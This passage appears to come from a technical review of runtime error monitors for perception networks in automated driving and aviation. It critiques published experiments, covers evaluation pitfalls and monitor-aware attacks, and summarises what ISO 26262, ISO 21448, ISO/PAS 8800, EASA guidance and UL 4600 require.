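Measured frame by frame, the monitor caught 76% of the errors with little downside. In the simulated drive, it prevented half of the accidents but also eliminated 80% of the driving. A single alarm ended the run, so an alarm at frame 44 eliminated the remaining 176 frames. A milder response would have preserved more of the driving, which is a reason to test the monitor with the response the vehicle will actually use.

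The same study tested a monitor for a drone that chooses an emergency landing zone from an aerial image. Safety gain was 0.805 when each candidate zone counted separately, but 0.108 when only the final choice counted. A false alarm can be dangerous because if the monitor rejects the last safe zone, the drone comes down by parachute wherever it is.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used the simple frame-counting version to compare three monitors for a network that finds the runway during landing. They trained the network, a small object detector called YOLOv5-n, on LARD, a public set of landing images. They split the images by runway, with 22 runways for training, 5 for validation and 79 others for testing. The 2,212 test images are synthetic and come from Google Earth Studio. An image counted as a failure if the network missed the runway or drew a wrong box. A box was wrong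 if its overlap with the true box was less than 70% of the total area the two boxes covered.

One monitor checks the ODD, using the aircraft's position and attitude and ignoring the image. It accepts a specified landing cone:

- distance from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km)
- vertical path angle from −2.2° to −3.8°
- lateral path angle within 4° of the centre
- roll and yaw within 10° either way, and pitch from −8° to 0°

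The written ODD also required clear daylight and a fully visible runway with distinctive markings. The dataset has no weather records, so the monitor checks only the cone.

The image-property monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and edge content. Dario and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to each property over the training images. The monitor flags an image if any property falls in an extreme tail of its distribution, such as the outermost 1%.

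The third is a box monitor with several boxes, which reads the network's last layer for each detected runway. Dario and colleagues fitted the boxes only to correct detections. In this they followed Guérin and colleagues, who raised a box monitor's average recall from 75% to 77% by leaving out wrong detections, while precision stayed at 68%.

Without a monitor, the network failed on 20.2% of the test images. The last column of the table, calculated from the other columns, gives the safety gain that the same number of alarms would produce on randomly chosen images.

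| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing cone | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Box monitor | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| Cone, then image properties | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
| Cone, then box monitor | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| Image properties, then box monitor | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 |
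| All three in series | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Only the box monitor clearly beats random alarms. It flags 20% of failures and 8% of the other images, while the image-property monitor flags 20% and 19%. The gain rises as monitors are added in series, but it would rise in much the same way if they raised alarms at random, so the rise is weak evidence for Dario and colleagues' claim that the monitors complement each other. Three independent monitors with these individual gains would reach a combined gain of 0.102, slightly more than the measured 0.097. The landing cone is justified separately because it keeps the system within the conditions its engineers designed it for, whether or not the network errs outside them.

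The second part of the experiment added brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and Gaussian noise to the test images, each at three levels. These fifteen corruptions don't change the flight data, so the cone monitor cannot react to them, and Dario and colleagues tested only the other two monitors. Residual hazard is the failure share minus the safety gain.

| Corruption and level | Failures | Image properties: SG / AC | Box monitor: SG / AC | Both in series: SG / AC |
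|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1 | 0.281 | 0.238 / 0.572 | 0.066 / 0.085 | 0.248 / 0.589 |
| Brightness 2 | 0.451 | 0.446 / 0.537 | 0.128 / 0.090 | 0.447 / 0.539 |
| Brightness 3 | 0.605 | 0.605 / 0.395 | 0.204 / 0.098 | 0.605 / 0.395 |
| Defocus blur 1 | 0.246 | 0.073 / 0.267 | 0.055 / 0.082 | 0.105 / 0.317 |
| Defocus blur 2 | 0.421 | 0.421 / 0.579 | 0.094 / 0.116 | 0.421 / 0.579 |
| Defocus blur 3 | 0.616 | 0.616 / 0.384 | 0.130 / 0.154 | 0.616 / 0.384 |
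| Fog 1 | 0.242 | 0.089 / 0.311 | 0.050 / 0.076 | 0.115 / 0.351 |
| Fog 2 | 0.261 | 0.199 / 0.587 | 0.057 / 0.086 | 0.211 / 0.602 |
| Fog 3 | 0.293 | 0.281 / 0.666 | 0.080 / 0.090 | 0.284 / 0.672 |
| Frosted blur 1 | 0.272 | 0.052 / 0.144 | 0.049 / 0.092 | 0.089 / 0.218 |
| Frosted blur 2 | 0.386 | 0.060 / 0.134 | 0.062 / 0.108 | 0.112 / 0.214 |
| Frosted blur 3 | 0.407 | 0.284 / 0.433 | 0.083 / 0.104 | 0.306 / 0.460 |
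| Gaussian noise 1 | 0.319 | 0.319 / 0.679 | 0.039 / 0.114 | 0.319 / 0.679 |
| Gaussian noise 2 | 0.600 | 0.600 / 0.400 | 0.037 / 0.146 | 0.600 / 0.400 |
| Gaussian noise 3 | 0.816 | 0.816 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.085 | 0.816 / 0.184 |

Where safety gain and availability cost add up to 1, the monitor rejects every image. The image-property monitor rejects all or nearly all images at all three noise levels, although the network is still right on 68% of images at the lowest level. This does not show that the monitor can tell correct results from wrong ones, though it may be a sensible response to a noisy camera. At the second level of frosted blur, the monitor flags 16% of failures and 22% of correct results, which is worse than chance.

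The box monitor fails differently, flagging 6% of failures and 46% of correct results under the strongest noise. It probably misses most failures because it can only check runways the network has detected, so it has nothing to flag when noise stops the network from detecting any.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still take away too much availability for safety-critical use.

### A monitor made of readable rules

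Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the same measures to a monitor that people can read. It ignores the network's features and looks at operating conditions: weather, type of road, time of day and five measures of image quality. The monitor learns typical examples, or prototypes, of these conditions and attaches a rule to each, of the form "if the conditions resemble this example, expect an error". For current conditions $o$, a prototype $p_k$ and a spread $\sigma_k$, the resemblance is

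$$\mu_k(o) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert o - p_k\rVert^2/\sigma_k^2}$$

This is 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 at a distance of one spread. Rules with such gradual membership are called fuzzy rules.

The method learned ten prototypes for a camera detector from 6,127 images in BDD100K. Two of them, a dark city street in clear weather and a city street on an overcast day, predicted errors. Salvi and colleagues excluded those two from the ODD, kept the 87% of another 2,626 images that fell inside it, and compared the monitor with other simple classifiers. They counted every missed object in one test and only missed cars in the vehicle's path in the other.

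| Monitor | Any missed object: SG / RH / AC | Missed car in path: SG / RH / AC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 / 0.194 / 0.236 | 0.0015 / 0.0023 / 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 / 0.290 / 0.208 | 0.0022 / 0.0035 / 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 / 0.221 / 0.206 | 0.0011 / 0.0038 / 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 / 0.442 / 0.050 | 0.0048 / 0.0009 / 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 / 0.397 / 0.014 | 0.0000 / 0.0050 / 0.032 |

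The results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the monitor increases safety more than other monitors do. The fuzzy monitor caught none of the dangerous misses, which occurred in about 11 frames, and it raised false alarms on 3.2% of frames. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have the same safety gain without reducing availability. Salvi and colleagues argue that the restricted operational design domain left little danger to remove. That may be true, but then this test cannot show that the monitor helps.

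A more basic problem with the comparison is that safety gain and residual hazard don't add up to the same total for every monitor, as they should. In the first test the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475, so the monitors probably were not tested on the same frames. The random monitor also flags 51% of failures and 39% of other frames, a larger gap than random flagging should produce on about 2,300 images. The readable rules may still be useful for recording where a detector is unreliable.

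### A matrix of faults and monitors

A test plan for a fusion network can start from the kinds of fault that the sensors and the scene can produce. The table gives the expected performance of each type of monitor on each kind of fault, based on how the monitor works. "Good" means it should flag most of the resulting failures, "partial" some, and "poor" few. An M marks combinations that someone has measured on a perception network, often one with a single camera.

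| Fault | Novelty score | Sensor agreement | Trained predictor | Output check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor missing | Good | Good | Partial | Partial |
| One sensor degraded | Partial, M | Good | Partial, M | Partial |
| Both sensors degraded alike | Partial | Poor | Partial | Partial |
| Sensors misaligned | Poor | Good | Partial | Poor |
| One sensor delayed | Poor | Good | Partial | Poor |
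| Unfamiliar object | Partial, M | Partial, M | Poor | Partial, M |
| Ordinary error | Poor, M | Partial, M | Partial, M | Partial, M |
| Attack designed without knowledge of the monitor | Partial, M | Partial | Partial | Partial, M |
| Attack designed against the monitor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The trained predictor's "Partial" rating depends on which faults its training data contained. Some of the evidence for sensor agreement comes from comparing outputs. Ferreira and colleagues describe one monitor that checks a camera network's labels against the geometry of LiDAR points, and another that compares detections from two cameras to look for missed objects.

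The table's empty cells matter more than those marked M, because no M comes from a test in which a monitor had to detect a sensor fault in a camera-LiDAR fusion network. A team building such a monitor has to fill in the empty cells itself by measuring safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost for each fault and severity.

It should then weight the results by how often each condition occurs. If condition $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of operation,

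$$SG_{use} = \sum_k \pi_k\, SG_k, \qquad AC_{use} = \sum_k \pi_k\, AC_k$$

On a test set split equally between clean runway images and images at the lowest noise level, the image-property monitor would have a safety gain of 0.18. If such noise occurs in only 1% of real images, the gain is 0.044 and the availability cost is 0.155, with almost all of that cost coming from clean images. Dario and colleagues argue that false alarms on corrupted images are acceptable because corruption is rare, but its rarity reduces the monitor's benefit on those images by the same factor as the harm from false alarms.

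### Withheld, combined and gradual faults

A monitor exists partly to catch faults that nobody foresaw, so its test should include faults its developers have not seen. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors of image classifiers against nine threats. Thresholds worked best when the data used to set them included the same threat as the test. Adding the eight other threats did not make up for leaving that one out. In 116 of 864 cases, choosing the threshold by the F1 score, a common combination of precision and recall, produced one that rejected every test image.

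For a fusion network, developers can withhold each fault in the matrix in turn. They must then keep that fault out of everything they tune, including the choice of layer, the training of the error predictor, and the threshold. They should report the results for withheld faults in a separate column, next to the results for faults used in tuning.

Dang and colleagues tested one threat at a time because they consider simultaneous threats unlikely. This is doubtful on the road, where rain often comes with darkness and a knock that loosens a camera can also dirty it. Combined faults can also hide each other. Fog brightens an image and dusk darkens it, so the average brightness may look normal in a foggy dusk. Six kinds of fault form 15 pairs, or 135 combinations with three levels per fault. If that is too many to test, the team can begin with pairs that share a cause and pairs that push a score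 in opposite directions.

Most corruption benchmarks apply a fault at a fixed level, but dirt and calibration drift build up slowly. A gradual-onset test increases the severity during a drive and records when harmful errors begin and when the monitor raises the alarm. If a fault grows evenly over ten minutes, harmful errors begin at 40% of full severity, and the alarm comes at 60%, the car drives for two minutes with faulty perception and no warning.

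The final test should use places that appear in neither the network's nor the monitor's training data. Splitting the data by drive does not guarantee this, because several drives may pass the same junction, putting its buildings and road markings in both the training and test sets. A new place can raise the share of images flagged, as in the runway data. If the image-property monitor flags the outermost 1% at each end of four properties, it should flag at most 8% of images similar to its training data. It flagged 19% of the clean test images, which show other runways.

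### Attacks aimed at the monitor

Residual hazard measures how often ordinary conditions lead to an error that the monitor misses. An attacker does not depend on chance, and can search for an input $x$ in the set

$$\{x : f(x)\ \text{is wrong and}\ s(x) \le \tau\}$$

where $s$ is the monitor's score and $\tau$ its alarm threshold. One such input may be enough, so a low residual hazard provides little protection against someone who is looking for it. An attacker who doesn't know about the monitor only tries to make the network wrong, which often disturbs its features enough to raise the alarm. One who knows the monitor can look for inputs that fool the network and keep its features normal. Tests that use only attacks designed without that knowledge therefore overstate the protection.

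This limit applies to *AD²* (2026), which presents a detector for attacks that interfere with a car's camera signal and tests driving with attacked images in the CARLA simulator. *AD²* assumes that attackers do not know about the detector and leaves those who do to future work. It argues that evading the detector would require very precise acoustic or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce amid noise. That may be true, but the argument concerns the attacker's equipment, and the study does not test the monitor against attackers who try to evade it.

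Perception systems that fuse several sensors can still fail when only one is attacked. Zhou (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five camera-radar fusion methods and found that moderate attacks on the camera images alone severely degraded both object detection and depth estimates. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for false LiDAR signals that includes camera-LiDAR fusion, found that stronger detectors cope better when an attack removes points but are easier to fool when it adds them. Tests of a monitor therefore need to include both kinds of attack, because success against one is weak evidence of success against the other.

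Consistency checks force an attacker to deceive more than one part of the system. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an object detector with a network that outlines objects in the same image, and detects an attack when their outputs disagree. An attack that changes both outputs in the same way would pass. This risk is real for systems with several sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes physical objects that deceive camera and LiDAR together, and a LiDAR attack that defeated eight perception methods, including some that used cameras, and evaded existing defences. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, researchers have developed defences one sensor at a time, although safety depends on how the system reconciles the sensors.

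It is hard to find tests of a latent monitor on fused sensors against an attacker who knows how the monitor works. A team should assume that its monitor offers no protection against such an attacker until it has run such a test with testers who have full access to the monitor.

### Signs of a misleading evaluation

Data leakage is the hardest evaluation error to notice from the published figures, because it makes them look good. It can occur when training and test frames come from the same drives, or when thresholds are chosen on the test frames. Artificial faults can cause a subtler form of leakage. If the same program generates the fog in both the training and test sets, a monitor can learn patterns specific to that program and do badly in real fog. Testing with a second fog simulator or a few recordings of real fog would expose this.

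Any evaluation should compare the monitor with two baselines, one that never raises an alarm and one that raises the same number of alarms at random. The runway and fuzzy-rule results look quite different beside these baselines. The evaluation should also include the strong external monitor from the earlier test procedure.

When a monitor separates unfamiliar data from familiar data almost perfectly, the data were often easy to separate. Researchers commonly take the unfamiliar pictures from another dataset, such as photographs of house numbers for a classifier trained on animals and vehicles. The two sets differ in almost everything, including the camera and the background, so a monitor can tell them apart even if it cannot notice a mailbox that resembles a pedestrian. If average brightness separates the two sets nearly as well as the monitor does, the test is too easy.

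Pooling clean and noisy images can mislead in the same way as pooling straight roads and turns. On the clean runway images, the image-property monitor flags 20% of failures and 19% of correct results, and on the images at the second noise level it flags everything. When the two sets are pooled, it catches 80% of failures with a false alarm rate of 46%, which looks clearly better than chance only because the network fails more often in noise.

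## What the safety standards require

A monitor that improves safety in tests must still meet the standards that assessors apply to the vehicle. Three of these standards cover a fusion network in a car, and each addresses hazards with different causes.

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers malfunctions caused by broken hardware or by mistakes in design or programming. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where every part works as built but the function isn't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI elements such as a perception network but replaces neither.

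| Event | Cause | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A camera stops sending images | A part has failed | ISO 26262 |
| A memory cell flips and changes one of the network's weights | Hardware fault inside an AI element | ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The network misses a pedestrian in glare | Nothing has failed, but the network performs too poorly in low sun | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |

A flipped memory cell and glare from a low sun can each leave the car with no bounding box for a pedestrian ahead, so the two faults can look identical from outside. Error-correcting memory can repair the flipped cell, but memory checks won't find the glare error, which can recur in every car that runs the same network. A latent monitor might flag both, but the team still needs separate evidence for each, from bit flips injected into the weights and from recordings made in low sun.

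Different standards also apply to different parts of the perception software. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) places the trained model under ISO/PAS 8800 and leaves the conventional code around it, such as preprocessing, under ISO 26262. In a BEVFusion detector, the code that shrinks the images would fall under ISO 26262, and the branches, merging layers and head would fall under ISO/PAS 8800.

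Developers also need to decide whether the monitor counts as AI. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, so it covers a trained error predictor. A Mahalanobis score is harder to classify, because ordinary code computes it but its mean and covariance come from data. Treating it as AI is the cautious choice, since those data can be as unrepresentative as a network's training set.

### ASILs and safety mechanisms

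Work under ISO 26262 starts with the vehicle. For each hazardous event that a malfunction could cause, engineers rate severity from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain). They rate exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, from E1 to E4. Controllability runs from C1, where people can easily avoid the harm, to C3, where they mostly can't. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce the table that converts these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Adding the three class numbers gives the same result:

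| S + E + C | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | ASIL D | ASIL C | ASIL B | ASIL A | QM |

QM (quality management) means that ordinary development practice is enough. Suppose a malfunction stops a car from braking for pedestrians in city traffic, and this hazard is rated S3 and E4. If a driver can normally brake instead, controllability is C2 and the grade is ASIL C. Without a driver, controllability is C3 and the grade rises to ASIL D.

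The grade passes down to the requirements for preventing the event, including those for safety mechanisms, which detect faults or keep them from causing harm. Skoglund and colleagues list the typical sensor faults in ISO 26262 as out-of-range signals, constant offsets, signals stuck at a plausible value, and oscillation. The listed countermeasures include comparing redundant inputs, correlating sensors, and checking that values are plausible. Comparing camera and LiDAR features resembles sensor correlation, but it would need its own evidence because features can be wrong in many more ways than a voltage can.

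A safety mechanism also has to detect a fault and react to it within the fault-tolerant time interval, before the fault can cause a hazard:

$$t_{detect} + t_{react} < t_{FTTI}$$

Suppose a frozen camera image could lead to a hazardous event after 0.8 seconds. At ten frames per second, a rule that needs three alarms in a row detects the fault within about 0.3 seconds and leaves 0.5 seconds to react. A rule that needs ten alarms takes up to a second, so it can't serve as the safety mechanism for this fault, however few false alarms it raises.

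A monitor often shares a computer with the network it checks, so the team must also show freedom from interference, meaning that a failure in one element can't spread to another and violate a safety requirement. The network's software could overwrite the monitor's memory, use up its processor time, or send it corrupted data. Protected memory, reserved processor time and checks on each message address these risks. The monitor must also treat missing features as a fault, or it will raise no alarm when the network crashes.

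### Numerical targets for hardware

ISO 26262 contains strict numerical targets, but they apply to random hardware faults, such as those from ageing or radiation. The basic quantity is diagnostic coverage, the share of an element's failure rate $\lambda$ that safety mechanisms detect or control:

$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{covered}}{\lambda_{total}}$$

The 2018 edition sets these values, which for ASIL B are only recommendations:

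| Grade | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Rate of violating the safety goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below $10^{-7}$ per hour |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below $10^{-7}$ per hour |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below $10^{-8}$ per hour |

The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware failure rate that comes from faults that can't violate the safety goal alone, either because they are harmless or because a safety mechanism controls them. The latent-fault metric concerns faults that stay hidden until another fault occurs, such as a failure in a backup, and is unrelated to the latent features of a network.

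Suppose camera electronics fail dangerously at a rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ per hour. Diagnostic coverage of 99% leaves a residual rate of $5\times10^{-9}$ per hour, which is within the ASIL D limit if nothing else contributes much. Coverage of 90% leaves $5\times10^{-8}$ per hour, five times the limit.

A monitor's recall on the network's errors is not diagnostic coverage in this sense. Hardware faults occur by chance at rates that manufacturers can estimate from earlier parts, but network errors come from what the network learned, and their frequency depends on where and when the car drives. The same network and monitor therefore have no single coverage figure. If a monitor flags 90% of errors by day and 40% at night, its recall is 65% when half of the errors happen at night and 45% when nine in ten do.

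ISO 26262 sets no permitted failure rate for software. Instead, developers follow a strict process and correct the errors they find. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, consider this approach unworkable for perception. Their example is a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with a distance error of at most 1 m. Intensive testing will always turn up violations, and retraining can make them rarer but can't guarantee that none remain.

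### Splitting an ASIL between two elements

ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers split a strict requirement between two redundant elements, usually giving each a lower grade. An ASIL D requirement can become C and A, B and B, or D and QM. Engineers write the original grade in brackets, so B(D) is a B requirement that came from a D requirement.

The elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to fulfil the original requirement alone. Independence is stricter than freedom from interference because it also rules out common-cause failures. If the team can't demonstrate independence, the original grade still applies. Decomposition doesn't change the hardware targets, so two B(D) elements together must still meet the ASIL D values.

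*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes decomposition for AI, using the example of a network responsible for an ASIL D function and a simple monitor built to ASIL B. The paper claims that the monitor provides the necessary diagnostic coverage and can put the vehicle in a safe state if the network fails silently. But by the rule above, an ASIL B monitor leaves the network with ASIL B requirements, which are still demanding for a component that nobody can inspect line by line. Reducing the network to QM would require a monitor built to ASIL D.

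That monitor would also have to catch every dangerous failure. Skoglund and colleagues show this with a monitor for a network that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. The monitor blocks the estimate when voltage and temperature indicate that the battery could overheat, which works because it measures signs of the danger directly. If a monitor can't intervene in every failure mode, the network itself must still meet part of the safety requirement.

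A latent monitor has no comparable measurement of whether a pedestrian is ahead. When TRIM is set to flag half of the frames in which the network misses road users, the other half go unflagged. A latent monitor also takes its input from the element it is supposed to back up, so developers have to examine its independence closely in the safety case.

### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 26262 assumes that the specified behaviour is safe. Werling and colleagues use potholes as an example. If nobody specified that the car should slow down for them, driving into one at full speed isn't a malfunction. ISO 21448 covers such gaps in the specification, and its 2022 edition also covers sensors and algorithms that perform too poorly.

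Its analysis links each insufficiency to the triggering conditions that turn it into dangerous behaviour. In the glare example, the insufficiency is that the network needs more contrast than the camera can deliver. The triggering condition is a low sun behind the pedestrian, and the dangerous behaviour is that the car doesn't brake. On a cloudy day the same insufficiency does no harm. Engineers can improve the camera, retrain the network, exclude low sun from the ODD, or add a monitor.

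ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Pedestrian in glare, after testing has revealed the problem | Overturned truck, if nobody has thought of it |
| Not hazardous | Ordinary traffic that the network handles | Unusual but harmless scenes |

Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. A monitor can help with both. Developers can measure its recall on a known hazard such as glare by using recordings made in low sun. For scenarios nobody has imagined, the nearest substitute is to test it on withheld faults, which provides only indirect evidence.

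A function rated QM under ISO 26262 can still require analysis under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues examine a driver-assistance function that allows hands-free driving on motorways. In their example, the perception system mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers the function there. They rate the event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which add up to 6 and give a QM rating. ISO 21448 still requires the team to assess the remaining risk because severity and controllability are both above zero.

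To decide whether that risk is acceptable, the team chooses a principle and a benchmark. It might require the vehicle to be at least as safe as comparable existing systems, or require its benefits to outweigh any new risks. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how the team derives an acceptance criterion from the benchmark and translates it into validation targets with pass and fail limits for specific test methods.

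Abbaspour and colleagues use a limit of one undesired event per million kilometres as an example. Road testing alone would need about 3 million kilometres without an event to demonstrate this with 95% confidence, because

$$e^{-3{,}000{,}000/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.05$$

Retraining the network would in principle restart the count, which is one reason developers also rely on simulation and tests of individual components.

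The search for unknown scenarios continues after release. Recordings triggered by a latent monitor help because they preserve moments when the features looked unusual, even if no accident followed. But if a fleet saves only flagged frames, the manufacturer won't learn about the errors the monitor misses. The manufacturer should also save a random sample, along with recordings triggered independently of the monitor, such as when a driver brakes hard.

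### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO sells the full text of ISO/PAS 8800, and the free previews end with the introduction. The clause descriptions here therefore rely on the clause headings and on published applications of the specification, not on the wording of the requirements.

Clause 9 covers how to derive AI safety requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues demonstrate this on a perception module that checks whether the car is inside its ODD. They start with one requirement, that the car must use diverse sensing to confirm that it is inside the ODD, and refine it in several ways. The table lists some of the refined requirements.

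| Basis | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy falls by less than 1% with position errors of 5 m, moderate camera noise, or light to moderate rain or fog |
| Reliability | At least 99% of classifications are right, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Even performance | Accuracy differs by at most 2% between regions and between dry and wet roads |
| Hazard analysis | The module computes its confidence at least five times a second, and requests a safe state within 100 ms if it drops below 0.80 |
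| Known insufficiencies | The module checks the sensors every ten minutes and recalibrates or switches sensing mode if the camera's projection error exceeds 2 pixels |
| Measures in the vehicle | Fusion weights adjust if a sensor delivers no valid data for 200 ms |

This pattern is useful for a fusion monitor because each number has a stated reason. The calibration check is also more direct than a latent score. For a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a one-degree rotation shifts the image by about 21 pixels, ten times the limit.

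Clause 9 also covers metrics, measurements and threshold design. The reliability requirement in the table shows why these need care. At five classifications a second, ten hours contain 180,000 classifications, and 99% accuracy allows 1,800 of them to be wrong. This is consistent with a limit of one false classification only if all 1,800 form a single unbroken error lasting six minutes, which would itself be dangerous. Abbaspour and colleagues present their numbers as a proof of concept, but a real specification would have to state whether it counts frames or events, and how long an event may last.

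Clause 10 covers architectural and development measures, and Annex G gives examples. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the annex has headings for architectural redundancy, out-of-distribution data, monitoring multiple scores, interpretable latent features, and monitoring a changing environment. These are the closest the document comes to the methods discussed here, but the annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance and sets no requirements. The draft also places latent features and multiple scores under training measures, so those entries may not concern monitoring on the road.

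Clause 11 covers the dataset life cycle, from requirements through design, verification and validation to maintenance. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that developers must be able to trace each safety requirement to the data requirements that support it, and back. For a monitor, the data includes the drives used to set its threshold. If the team claims 95% recall in glare, the 59 independent failures it needs as evidence must all have occurred in glare.

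Clause 14 covers operation, including technical safety measures, field data, and regular re-evaluation of the safety argument. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, a modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to the road. After retraining, the monitor's reference data and threshold should go through the same approval. A monitor that keeps adjusting itself to recent drives is poorly suited to this process, because the version on the road soon differs from the approved one.

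### The missing link from vehicle risk to component targets

Werling and colleagues, from BMW, a safety consultancy, an engineering company and the Technical University of Munich, raise a more basic objection. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They argue that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explains how to do this for cars that drive without constant human supervision. ISO 21448 calls for this breakdown, but they find it vague about the method.

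Suppose a car meets $e$ pedestrians in its path per kilometre and the network misses each with probability $q$. The monitor flags a miss in time with probability $r$, and the response then prevents the collision with probability $w$. The collision rate is

$$R = e\,q\,(1 - r w)$$

With $e = 0.01$, $q = 0.001$ and both $r$ and $w$ at 0.9, the rate is 1.9 collisions per million kilometres. To meet a limit of one per million, the monitor would have to catch every miss. If the network missed half as many pedestrians, a recall of 89% would be enough. The required recall therefore can't be set by considering the monitor alone. The formula underestimates the collision rate if fog makes the network miss more pedestrians and the monitor catch fewer of those misses.

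The problem is smaller for driver assistance. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system with a simple steering limiter, built to ASIL D, that prevents violent movements. The driver can correct milder errors, so one failure per 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and field tests can demonstrate that rate. Without a driver to step in, perception has to meet much stricter targets.

Their solution is to measure components separately and combine the results in a model of the vehicle. In one example, the car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, which leads to estimated miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail together is

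$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1\times10^{-5}$$

Without this model, the complete system would need about 100,000 successful test stops to support the same estimate. The reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. If fog caused two sensors to fail together in one encounter in 10,000, the failure probability would be about ten times higher, and a test of 1,000 encounters would have only about a 10% chance of including such a case.

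A direct published reply to the criticism is hard to find. ISO's introduction confirms that ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't cover hazard and risk analysis, which it assigns to vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or specific standards such as ISO/TS 5083, then still in preparation. That explains where the analysis belongs but doesn't supply the missing method. Abbaspour and colleagues offer a partial answer, a loop in which developers measure the component, estimate the vehicle's risk, and tighten the requirements if the risk is too high. The loop can correct a bad requirement, but it still needs a model that connects component errors to accidents.

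### Aviation and general standards

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing its own guidance for AI. Stefani (2026) reports that applicants must demonstrate ODD completeness, which means verifying the system under all relevant operating conditions. The runway experiment would not meet this requirement because its dataset contained no weather records. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also suggests asking applicants how they detect performance degradation, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

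Most of this framework is still provisional. EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper in March 2024 and Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. The proposed issue extends the guidance to advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. Separately, EASA began the formal process of proposing detailed specifications in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported plans for a second proposal in 2026.

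UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe in a stated use. Developers can therefore use unusual techniques such as latent monitoring, but they have to explain in the safety case why the technique is good enough.

ISO also works with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) on guidance for all industries. Their technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. A simple rule-based monitor fits the second case well, but a trained monitor is itself AI inside a safety function. A more detailed series, TS 22440, is in preparation, and the scope of its proposed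 Part 2 also includes conventional functions that keep AI systems safe.

The table gives the latest known status of each document, as of the autumn of 2026.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition current; vocabulary part of the next edition still a working draft in July 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 edition |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024; marked for revision in June 2026 |
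| EASA concept paper | Issue 2 published; comments on Proposed Issue 03 closed in August 2026 |
| EASA detailed specifications | Proposal of November 2025 |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023; still the latest in June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | January 2024; current in August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Part 3 a committee draft; voting closed in April 2026 |

### No required method and no pass mark

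Judging by their public parts and the papers that apply them, none of these documents requires latent-space monitoring or sets a minimum recall, minimum AUROC or maximum false alarm rate for it. ISO/PAS 8800 explains in its introduction that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the product or process. It focuses instead on how to build an argument for a particular project.

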